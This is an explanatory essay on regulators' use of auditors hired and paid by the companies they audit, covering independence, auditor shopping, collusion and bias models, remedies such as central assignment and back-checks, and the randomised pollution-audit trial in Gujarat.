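# Auditors hired by the companies they audit: independence and capture in safety regulation

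## How the hired-evaluator model works and why regulators use it

Many laws on pollution, product safety and finance require a company to hire an outside auditor to check whether it complies. One example is the European Union's emissions trading system, which covers the carbon dioxide output of large plants. It included more than 11,000 plants in thirty countries when McAllister described it in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (2012). Once a year, a plant adds up its emissions and writes a report. It chooses, hires and pays an accredited verification firm, and gives the firm access to its records. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether the report is free of material misstatement, which at the time meant an error above two or five per cent, depending on the type of plant. The plant sends this opinion and its own figures to the national regulator, and no government inspector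 has to visit.

In a hired-evaluator model, a regulated company selects and pays the outside body that assesses it for a regulator or the public. The company being assessed is the auditee, and the auditors whom a regulator has licensed, registered or designated make up the approved list. In the United States, private assessors check imported food, children's products, medical devices, telephones and workplace electrical equipment, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. Private stations also test cars for smog in California, and private auditors have inspected school lunch programmes in Rhode Island.

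### Audits, third parties and independence

An audit compares what a company or product does with a standard set beforehand. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses roughly this definition in its survey of American audit regimes. This makes an audit narrower than an open inquiry into harm, since a plant can pass and still do damage that the standard does not cover. Regulators tend to speak of verifying data, certifying products and inspecting sites, all of which fall under "conformity assessment". Accreditation differs from these because it assesses the auditor rather than the company or product being audited.

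Audits conventionally fall into three types, depending on the auditor's relation to the company being audited. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner, or someone that partner hires, checks that the company is keeping to the contract. In a third-party audit, an outside body takes on the job specifically to audit the company, usually against a set standard. The meaning of "third party" varies, however. Raji and colleagues include government inspectors, while McAllister uses the term only for private auditors paid by the regulated company.

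So calling an auditor a "third party" does little to establish its independence. Raji and colleagues therefore distinguish internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the auditee, from external oversight, by people with none. A consultant on the company's payroll for a month can be a third party and still count as internal. Raji and colleagues write that if the auditee also decides what the auditor may look at, and little happens after the report, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit".

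Accountants have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if it bases its judgments on the evidence, regardless of what the client wants to hear. It is independent in appearance if it has no ties that would lead a sensible outsider to doubt this. McAllister similarly separates formal independence, which any outside firm has by definition, from objectivity, which it may lack. Outsiders cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, so rules mostly govern ties such as shareholdings, side contracts, former jobs and years spent with one client. An auditor can satisfy all of these rules and still favor the client. In the worst outcome, called auditor capture, the auditor's judgments serve the auditee's interests instead of those of the people who rely on the audit.

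### Seven questions about any audit regime

Regimes that look alike on paper can differ a good deal in who holds power over the auditor. Seven questions bring the differences out.

1. Who writes the standard? A legislature or agency may do so, or it may adopt the text of a private body such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose standards the public has to buy.
2. Who approves the auditors? California's Air Resources Board accredits emissions verifiers itself. The American food safety law of 2011 adds a layer: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises accreditation bodies, and these accredit the auditors.
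3. Who selects the auditor for a particular job? It may be the auditee, but a regulator, a lottery, an insurer or a large customer could equally do it.
4. Who pays? A company can bear the whole cost of an auditor that it had no part in choosing.
5. Who can dismiss the auditor? A client does it by hiring someone else next year. A regulator does it by suspending or withdrawing accreditation, which costs the auditor all its regulated clients at once.
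6. Who receives the report? Private auditors by habit address their client. McAllister describes a gap between the rich account that the client gets and the bland pass-or-fail opinion that outsiders see. The food law pushes the other way and obliges auditors to inform the FDA immediately of conditions that could cause a serious risk to public health.
7. Who checks the auditor's work? An agency can accompany auditors on their visits, review a sample of their files each year, or buy products off the shelf and test them. It can also order a back-check, a second and independent measurement of something already audited.

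A state-approved list limits who may audit, but the auditee often chooses the auditor from that list and pays it. Raji and colleagues found that every regime in their survey in which the auditee selected and paid a third-party auditor also had an accreditation scheme. Few of the surveyed regimes required auditors to rotate between auditees.

Massachusetts delegates many regulatory decisions about hazardous waste sites to state-licensed consultants. State law requires the site's owner to hire one of these consultants, who places the site in a hazard tier, approves the scope of the work, selects the remedy and certifies that the cleanup is complete. The same consultant often carries out much of the cleanup, which McAllister calls a problematic blurring of regulator and regulated. The licence is evidence of competence, but it does not stop owners from looking for the consultant who will be easiest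 to satisfy, a practice known as auditor shopping, or remove the consultant's own interest in being hired again.

### Why regulators delegate

Regulators most commonly use hired evaluators because they have too few inspectors. In 2006 the United States imported 9.1 million shipments of food. The FDA inspected 115,000 of them, a little over one per cent, and sent 20,000 samples to a laboratory. Under the Clean Water Act, the number of regulated facilities doubled over ten years while the states' enforcement budgets stayed roughly flat.

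Deterrence suffers directly from figures like these. On the standard theory a company obeys a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it:

p × F > G

Here p is the probability of detection in a given year, F is what the company loses if the regulator catches it, and G is what it gains from a year of violation. If inspection exposes a violation in one year out of four, F has to be more than four times G to deter the company. An auditor who visits every plant every year brings p closer to one, so a modest penalty is enough. This assumes that the auditor reports what it finds.

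McAllister, who favours wider use of the model, thinks deterrence is only part of the case for it. Many companies break rules they have not understood, which a verifier can explain. Managers also tend to behave better when they know an outsider is coming. Some kinds of regulation cannot work if only a sample of companies is checked. In an emissions market, every plant must hold enough allowances to cover its emissions, so one plant's false figures damage the value of everyone's allowances.

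Regulators also use the model because the expertise already exists. Companies commission audits before mergers, for instance, or because a retailer requires them of its suppliers, and a large inspection industry serves this demand. Some of its biggest firms date from the nineteenth century, when marine insurers hired inspectors to check whether ships carrying insured goods were seaworthy. Those inspectors worked for the party that would lose money if the ship sank, whereas modern auditors more often work for the company being inspected. An agency that uses this industry for its audit programme does not have to train its own inspectors, and it can reach factories abroad that its officials lack the staff and authority to visit.

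The model also makes companies pay for checking the risks they create, which seems fairer than charging taxpayers. Agencies can charge inspection fees instead, but the fees often fall short of the real cost, companies fight increases, and legislatures neglect to update them. Requiring companies to hire an auditor avoids the yearly argument over fees. The cost need not be large. California's regulator estimated it at $2,000 to $8,000 a year for a small facility such as a cement plant, and $10,000 to $40,000 for refineries, utilities and manufacturers with several sites. Even so, a flat cost burdens small firms most.

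It is harder to say how much the state saves. Before Massachusetts began its waste-site programme, the agency estimated that it would need 519 staff to run cleanups directly and 324 if private consultants did the core work. In 2005 it had 165. McAllister rightly cites these figures as an example of reduced public cost, but the agency was also overseeing its licensed consultants with about half the staff it had estimated it would need under that arrangement.

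ACUS lists several possible benefits for companies, including faster permission to market a product and the chance to satisfy several agencies or countries with one assessment. Setting up the programme can also cause delay, and ACUS asks agencies to take this into account.

Finally, a private auditor can see things that a company will not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for auditing the developers of the most capable AI systems mainly on this. Many details that bear on safety are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them, so publication alone cannot give outsiders grounds for trust. An auditor under a duty of confidence can read the secret material and publish a conclusion. McAllister adds that companies may talk more freely to someone who has no power to fine them. But confidentiality also prevents the public from seeing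 what the auditor found, and private inspectors have traditionally treated what they learn as their client's property.

Political opposition can also leave a regulator with little choice but to rely on private evaluators. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) describes two fields, fire safety and kosher food, where political opposition and limited resources hampered public regulation while private certifiers did reliable work. The certifiers' success depended on particular conditions, so it does not show that hired certifiers are reliable in general.

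### Public inspectors and publicly assigned auditors

The obvious alternative is inspection by government officials. Their salaries do not depend on the company's goodwill, they answer to courts and elected governments, and what they learn on site stays with the agency that writes the rules. That knowledge matters because an agency that stops inspecting may, after some years, no longer know enough to supervise the people who inspect in its place. Handing over the decision itself also raises a constitutional concern. Whether a plant complies is often a matter of interpretation, and McAllister takes seriously the view that such decisions belong to the state.

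Public inspection also has drawbacks. It needs permanent staff with rare skills, and the inspections may not take place. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for example, the agency responsible for offshore drilling in the United States had inspected less often than the law required. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and describes a trade-off between independence and efficiency. Public bodies rank highest on independence, but they cannot readily expand when demand rises, and they tend to build expertise only where the public cares about the risk. Auditors chosen by the company they audit are flexible but have reason to be lenient. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where failure could be catastrophic, the information was sensitive and there were few companies, as in the cybersecurity of nuclear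 plants. They left more to private firms where there were too many devices or accounts for officials to examine each one. This pattern comes from nine cases, and the paper does not measure which regimes worked better. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff, based on the size of the industry in 2024.

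Delegation still costs the government money, because it has to accredit the auditors, read their reports, repeat some of their work and remove the bad ones. McAllister argues that a few dozen verifiers are easier to watch than thousands of plants, and that the model is likely to be cheaper than enlarging the inspectorate to reach the same level of compliance. She does not measure this, and she concedes that combined public and private costs may rise. The main reason for doubt, found in her own account, is that an agency that lacked the money to inspect companies is likely to lack the money to inspect auditors.

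A second alternative, central assignment, keeps the private auditor but leaves the selection to a regulator, a lottery or some other mechanism that the audited company does not control. The fee can come from the public budget, an industry levy or a pool that all the companies pay into. The company can therefore still pay for the audit, but it can no longer reward or punish a particular auditor. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. The strongest evidence for their recommendation is a randomised trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

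Central assignment has its own drawbacks. Public tendering is slow, and the agency has to judge how much work each site needs and what fee is fair, whereas a company hiring its own auditor can ask for quotes. A levy invites the same political resistance as an inspection fee. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work, which can create conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues consider pools run by regulators, industry levies, and payment by insurers, who have a financial interest in estimating risk accurately. They find little empirical evidence on how well any of these works, and they recommend only research into which would suit the AI industry, not adopting any of them yet.

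## Why an auditor paid by the company may report leniently

An auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee. Economists have studied this incentive since the early 1980s, mostly in financial auditing, but their reasoning applies to any auditor the client can replace. Some psychologists argue that the arrangement also biases auditors who do not intend to cheat. If so, heavier penalties would help less than the economic account suggests.

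### What a repeat client is worth

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained why losing a client is costly even in a competitive market. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out her argument. The first audit of a new client costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the company operates. Audit firms competing for the client expect these later savings, so they bid less than the first audit will cost them, a practice known as low-balling. The winning firm makes up the loss by charging more than later audits cost. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent, because part of it only repays the initial loss. If the client leaves early, the auditor does not recover the whole loss, which gives the client bargaining power.

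An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive can be. An auditor earns a margin of 40 on a client each year, and it values money received a year from now at 0.9 of money received today. A client that passes its audit renews the contract with probability 0.95, and one that fails renews with probability 0.5. If V is the present value of a client that always passes, then

V = 40 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V

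so V = 40 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 276.

Now suppose the auditor finds a violation this year and expects to pass the client in every later year. An honest fail lowers the chance of renewal by 0.45, and therefore costs the auditor

0.9 × (0.95 − 0.5) × 276 ≈ 112

or almost three years' margin. This is the repeat-business incentive: the auditor's gain from a verdict that makes the client more likely to hire it again.

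A false pass saves the auditor 112. Let q be the probability that someone exposes it, and L the total amount the auditor would then lose, including fines, damages and income from other clients. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly if q × L is greater than 112. If 5 per cent of false passes are exposed, L has to exceed about 2,230, which is 56 years of margin from this client. If 20 per cent are exposed, L only has to exceed about 560.

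Being paid by the company gives an auditor a reason to report leniently only if the company is less likely to renew the contract after a fail than after a pass. If the result did not affect renewal, the auditor would lose no income by reporting honestly.

In the example, a firm low-balling in a fully competitive market might accept a first-year loss of up to 236, the value of all the later margins. That loss cannot be undone whatever the auditor reports, so in theory only the margins still to come should influence the auditor. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) nevertheless cites some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to go along with a client.

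Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall with experience of a client in the way DeAngelo assumed. The incentive to report leniently requires only that repeat clients are profitable, for whatever reason, but profits are hard to observe. Researchers often treat unusually high fees as a sign of profit. Moon (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For*, cites a finding that these premiums persist when a client changes auditors, which suggests that they largely reflect the cost of auditing a difficult company. Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence from the profits of Britain's largest audit firms. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) earned higher margins than their rivals, and their profitability rose with the size and complexity of the client. Auditors may therefore lose the most money when they lose the clients whose false accounts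 could do the most damage.

### Auditor shopping

Auditors seem to lose business when they report problems. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite studies from 1988 and 1992 in which clients were more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A later study by Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe covered 358 American audit firms over 13 years. American law requires auditors to report serious flaws in a client's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. For each flaw an auditor reported, its client growth fell by 2.2 per cent on average, as Quartz reported in *Accounting firms lose work when they hold clients accountable*. Auditors that reported such flaws also had revenue growth 8 per cent lower than competitors that did not.

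These figures do not measure renewal directly, and auditors who report many flaws may have weaker clients, which are more likely to go out of business. The 45-point gap in the example could be far too large. If the gap were 5 points, an honest fail would cost the auditor about 12, and a penalty of about 250 would deter a false pass at a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

A company can also shop for a lenient auditor before the audit begins, and this can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors would each independently pass a borderline plant with probability 0.3. If a lottery assigns one of them, the plant passes 30 per cent of the time. If the company can learn all three opinions in advance and hire the most favourable auditor, the plant passes 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). The public sees only the verdict of the auditor who was hired. Similar reasoning appears in models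 of ratings shopping by companies that issue bonds. Over time, shopping moves business towards lenient auditors, so the average audit becomes weaker even if no auditor lowers its standards.

A company can most easily shop for a lenient auditor when auditors have known records or give informal opinions before signing a contract, and when changing auditors is cheap. Auditors who low-ball their initial fees make changing cheaper. More competition gives the company more auditors to try, and researchers have looked for this effect in vehicle inspection records.

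Many companies want a good auditor, however. In an essay, Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio estimated how clients choose auditors, using the results of official inspections of American audit firms to measure quality. They found that clients, on average, preferred auditors with better results. But Cowle and Rowe found signs that companies avoid auditors known for reporting flaws. Both can be true, because most companies may prefer a good auditor while the minority with something to hide shop for a lenient one.

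### When reputation is enough

DeAngelo also identified an incentive for auditors to report honestly. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), her second paper of that year, defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both find a breach in the client's accounting and report it. An auditor who hides a breach to keep one client may lose the others if the truth comes out. The future margins on those other clients work like a bond that the auditor forfeits. Large firms have more to forfeit, so DeAngelo expected them to be more independent.

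In the example, each additional client that leaves costs the auditor 276. With no other penalty and a 5 per cent risk of exposure, honest reporting is more profitable only if a scandal would drive away more than eight other clients. At a 20 per cent risk, the threshold is just over two. If a scandal would drive away half of the auditor's other clients, honest reporting is more profitable only if the auditor has at least 17 other clients of the same size at a 5 per cent risk, or at least five at a 20 per cent risk.

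This is the case for limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats spreading fees over many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing. Under the assumptions above, one client could safely provide just under 6 per cent of the auditor's business if the risk of exposure is 5 per cent, and just under 20 per cent if the risk is 20 per cent.

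The bond is weaker when a firm is habitually lenient. A firm that falsely passes 20 clients protects about 2,230 in future business and runs a 64 per cent risk that at least one case comes to light, so the penalty has to exceed about 3,480 to deter it. Reputation would have to be worth more than for a single false pass, because the firm can lose it only once. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues add that an individual partner's career can depend on a single account even when the firm could easily survive without it. A revenue limit for the whole firm does not remove the partner's dependence on that account.

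Reputation also has to matter to whoever chooses the auditor. A company selling shares wants investors to believe its accounts. Simunic and Stein note that companies often replace a local accountant with a well-known national firm when they first sell securities to the public. A plant that needs a certificate only to satisfy a regulator has much less reason to pay for a respected auditor, since any auditor on the approved list will do. The reputation argument is therefore weaker for most compliance audits than for the financial audits it was meant to explain.

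Even in finance, the evidence is mixed. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite two studies that found no effect of firm size on independence. If clients valued the reputation of large firms, they would probably also pay more for it. Simunic and Stein describe a study of 397 American audits in which the eight largest firms charged no more than the rest, and one of 136 Australian companies in which they charged more. Neither result is conclusive, because large firms may also have lower costs.

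Auditors lose reputation when outsiders can see that an audit was poor, according to research cited in *Auditor reputation, client IPOs, and audit firm data breaches*. But even after misreporting comes to light, the auditor often escapes official punishment. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) examined 533 cases of misreported accounts in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the auditor who had signed the accounts in 93 of them, or 17 per cent. Auditors were probably not at fault in every case, and investors can sue separately, so this figure is not an estimate of q. Still, the risk of punishment shrinks quickly when punishment takes several steps. If three in ten cases came to light and the regulator charged 17 per cent of the auditors involved, an auditor's risk of a charge would be about 5 per cent.

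Lawsuits have also become less of a threat to auditors. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, studied shareholder suits since a 1995 American law restricted them. The number of suits against auditors fell, courts dismissed more of them, and settlements declined in recent years. Better auditing could not explain the whole decline.

### Deals between auditor and company

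A company can reward its auditor for a pass as well as threaten to leave after a fail. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published 1986) studied organisations in which a principal relies on a supervisor to report on an agent. In an audit regime, the regulator is the principal, the auditor the supervisor and the company the agent. If the auditor finds something the company wants hidden, the two can share the gain from hiding it. Tirole argued that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervision and honest communication. To prevent them, the regulator has to make reporting worth more to the auditor than the company would pay for silence, or reduce what the company gains from silence.

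Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, modelled shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. In their model, a manager who faces a larger penalty will pay a larger bribe to avoid it, so the shareholders must pay more to keep the auditor honest. As a result, the harshest available punishment is not the best policy in the model, even if auditing is free. The simple deterrence condition p × F > G leaves this out because it treats the probability of detection, p, as independent of the fine, F.

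Suppose an auditor loses 2,500 if a false pass is exposed, and the risk of exposure is 5 per cent. The expected penalty is 125, slightly more than the 112 that an honest fail would cost the auditor in the earlier example, so the auditor reports honestly. But if a fail would bring the company a fine of 500, the company can offer the auditor a consulting contract that earns a profit of 20. A false pass now pays for the auditor, and the company still avoids most of its expected loss. Doubling the fine lets the company offer more. The contract may be for real work, so nobody has to mention a bribe.

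Preventing such deals is harder when the principal cannot tell which auditors are honest. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), the principal can deter collusion only by rewarding every auditor who refuses a bribe, including those who would have refused anyway. Allowing some collusion avoids this expense but weakens deterrence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) considers auditors who are paid either to misreport what they found or not to look at all. An auditor who never looked has no finding to hide, so reviewing its files may reveal little, but a back-check at the plant can still find the violation.

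These models explain how collusion could happen but contain no data on how often it does. The 1993 model is also little help in judging whether outside auditors are independent, because Kofman and Lawarree assume the independence that critics of the hired-evaluator model question. In their model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors are expensive but do not.

### Which part of the incentive each remedy changes

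In the repeat-business model, honesty pays when

risk of exposure × penalty > 0.9 × renewal gap × value of the client

where the renewal gap is the difference between the chance of renewal after a pass and after a fail. The main remedies act on different parts of this condition.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | Renewal gap | The cost of an honest fail falls from 112 to zero, because the company no longer controls renewal. |
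| Fixed term without dismissal or reappointment | Renewal gap | The cost also falls to zero. |
| Back-checks | Risk of exposure | Raising the risk from 5 to 20 per cent cuts the necessary penalty from about 2,230 to about 560. |
| Liability | Penalty | At a 5 per cent risk, liability and other losses together have to exceed about 2,230. |
| Limit on revenue from one client | Value of the client compared with the auditor's other business | A limit of 5 per cent is enough at a 5 per cent risk, if half of the other clients would leave after a scandal. |

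Fixed terms work only if the company cannot reappoint the auditor. Suppose each contract lasts five years and renewal depends on the verdict in the last year, with the same probabilities as before. A client that always passes is then worth about 373 to the auditor at the start of a contract, and an honest fail in the last year costs the auditor about 151, more than under annual renewal. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues propose a term of perhaps five years in which the company cannot dismiss the auditor, after which a different audit firm takes over. They would also ban auditors from selling other services to the client or taking jobs there, since either could restore the incentive to please it.

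Back-checks can increase both an auditor's risk of exposure and the penalty that follows. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects American audit firms and publishes reports on its findings. According to research described in the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020), when a client later goes bankrupt, a report of past deficiencies strengthens the case against its auditor and leads to more lawsuits.

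An auditor cannot pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover, which limits its liability in practice. Legislatures can also reduce that liability. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues point out that a 1995 American law ended the rule that could make an auditor pay for an entire loss it had only partly caused, so an auditor now generally pays only for its own share.

Joshua Ronen proposed replacing compulsory audits with insurance. Companies would buy insurance to protect investors against false accounts, and the insurers would hire the auditors. An insurer loses money when an auditor misses a problem, so it has reason to drop a lenient auditor. The pollution-audit trial in Gujarat tested several changes to auditors' incentives together.

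### Bias without intent to cheat

The economic models treat leniency as a choice. But *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) argues that auditors need not be corrupt to report leniently, because people with a stake in a conclusion cannot judge the evidence impartially. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues develop this into a theory of "moral seduction", in which pressure from clients gradually distorts the judgment of professionals who believe they are being fair.

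They describe several ways this can happen. People look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want and examine contrary evidence more critically. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's usual task is to approve figures the client has prepared. Small concessions can grow. An auditor might accept a borderline practice one year, overlook a slightly worse one the next to avoid questioning its earlier decision, and eventually help conceal a clear violation.

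Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this theory on 139 auditors from a Big Four firm. Each read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half were told that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into the company. Those assigned to work for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those assigned to the investor, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the two groups. It also made no difference whether auditors gave their own valuation before or after seeing the company's, although the theory suggests that approving someone else's figures first should increase the bias.

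A second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They read about a company for sale. The advisers first reported to their clients, then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if this came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

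The experimenters also varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of the client's result, and some could earn future business at the client's discretion. This last group was in much the same position as an auditor hoping for renewal. The type of pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, and even the fixed-fee advisers favoured their clients. But there were only 56 advisers across six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A third experiment paid every adviser a fixed fee and varied how well they knew their clients. The advisers again favoured their clients, even those they had never met, and closer contact made no significant difference.

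If much of the bias is unconscious, fines and lawsuits will have limited effect, because auditors do not think they are doing anything wrong. Disclosing the conflict of interest may not help either. According to Martin's summary of a 2002 article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that investors cannot properly allow for such a conflict and that disclosing it may make auditors more biased. Back-checks could still help by showing auditors where they went wrong. The fixed-fee results suggest that changing how auditors are paid is not enough if they still regard the company as their client.

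The experiments are much weaker evidence about audit firms than about individual judgment. None of the participants could lose a licence, face a lawsuit or damage their reputation. In real firms, colleagues may review a decision before anyone signs it, which could correct the bias, or reinforce it if the colleagues also want to keep the client. The advisers in the later experiments were supposed to help one side, whereas auditors have a duty to be neutral. The advisers' private valuations may also partly reflect a wish to be consistent with what they had told their clients. The study of professional auditors avoids some of these problems, but its cases were hypothetical and deliberately ambiguous, so the eight-point difference it found does not show that auditors would approve an obvious fraud. It also had no neutral group, so the auditors working for the investor may have been unusually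 strict.

Mark Nelson, an accounting researcher, argued that reformers should trust the profession and gather more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Yet Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that only indirect evidence showed that the client's power to hire and fire reduces audit quality. Laboratory studies cannot fill that gap, because doing so requires comparing real auditors under different hiring rules and independently measuring what they should have found.

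## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: a randomised trial of who hires and pays

In 2009 the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, agreed to a randomised trial of new audit rules. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial. The researchers changed the rules for about half of the audited plants in two regions and left the rest under the existing ones. Independent engineers then returned to a sample of the plants and measured the pollution again.

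### The audit scheme before the trial

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board monitors about 20,000 plants. In 1995 farmers sued the state for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the trial. The state's High Court responded by ordering yearly outside audits on top of the board's own inspections, and the scheme began in 1996.

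Whether a plant needed an audit depended on what it made, how much waste water it discharged and where the water went. Engineering colleges audited the most polluting class of plants. Private firms audited the next most polluting class, which included some dye makers discharging between 25,000 and 100,000 litres a day. The trial covered only the private firms and their clients.

The board licensed these firms and recertified their audit teams every two years. Each team had four members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The team spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board the following February.

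Cheating was risky on paper, but the plant chose its auditor and paid it directly, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. The board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report and void that auditor's reports on other plants. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity, and one whose report showed a violation faced a fine or closure.

Auditors and plants told the researchers a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

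The board gave the audits only a cursory review because it considered them too inaccurate to use. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the scheme because the board never acted on the reports. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to follow up on the reports (Pande 2016). The board did punish violations it believed were real. In the year before the trial, about 10 per cent of the plants that later filed audits had their electricity or water cut off at least once, so an honest audit could seriously harm a plant.

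### What the researchers changed

The researchers drew up a provisional list of 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and randomly chose half of them for new rules. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups. That left 473 plants, 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool raised for the study. The fee covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit. Engineering colleges also back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' plant readings. Their staff arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Half of these visits took place within 10 days of the audit.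 Auditors knew about the back-checks, but in the first year the researchers did not specify a penalty for inaccurate readings.

In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied. They averaged the results separately for water and air, and combined them:

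accuracy score = (water average + air average) / 2

A score of zero means the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay therefore stayed at 45,000.

The researchers also needed true readings from plants under the old rules for comparison, so in the last audit season of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of plants in both groups. Auditors did not know that plants under the old rules could be back-checked, and the researchers did not give the results to the board. About six months after the last audits, engineers took 2,953 samples at 408 plants to see whether emissions had changed.

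### Reported and true pollution

The gap was most striking for particulates, the fine solid matter in chimney smoke. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did.

The table compares audits with back-checks from the same season. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The figures for all pollutants are approximate and derived from the paper's regression estimates.

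| Share of readings | Old rules, audits | Old rules, back-checks | New rules, audits | New rules, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| All pollutants, just below the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Particulates, just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than back-checks found it. The new rules cut this gap to about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. The gap disappeared for air pollutants and shrank by about 60 per cent for water pollutants. Some false reporting clearly continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

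The auditors' readings clustered below the limit, but the back-checks did not. This rules out two innocent explanations, because both sets of readings would have clustered there if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level most plants could already meet.

Another possible explanation is that plants knew when the auditor was coming and ran more cleanly that day. This may account for part of the gap, but it does not explain why the back-checks also produced more very low readings than the auditors reported. Plants with such low emissions had no reason to want a false reading. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure slightly under the limit than to take a sample.

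In each year of the trial, roughly 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit. The comparison could be biased if the plants that didn't file differed between the treatment and control groups. When the researchers reweighted the data so that the plants that filed resembled the whole sample, the estimated reduction in false compliance was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

### The same auditors under both sets of rules

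The new rules might have worked only by attracting more honest auditors. The researchers could test this because some firms audited plants assigned to them while still selling audits to plants under the old rules. Nine of the 42 firms did so in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second.

Across audit reports from both years, readings under the new rules were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, the difference was 18 percentage points. Reported pollution also rose within firms, by 0.131 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, this increase is about 27 milligrams per litre, almost as much as the limit of 30.

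So the same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it and whether anyone might check its work. A firm with several teams could have sent its most careful people to the assigned plants, but that would also be a response to the new rules. When the researchers use back-checks to allow for changes in true pollution, the sample is much smaller and the estimated improvement within firms (0.153 standard deviations) is not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

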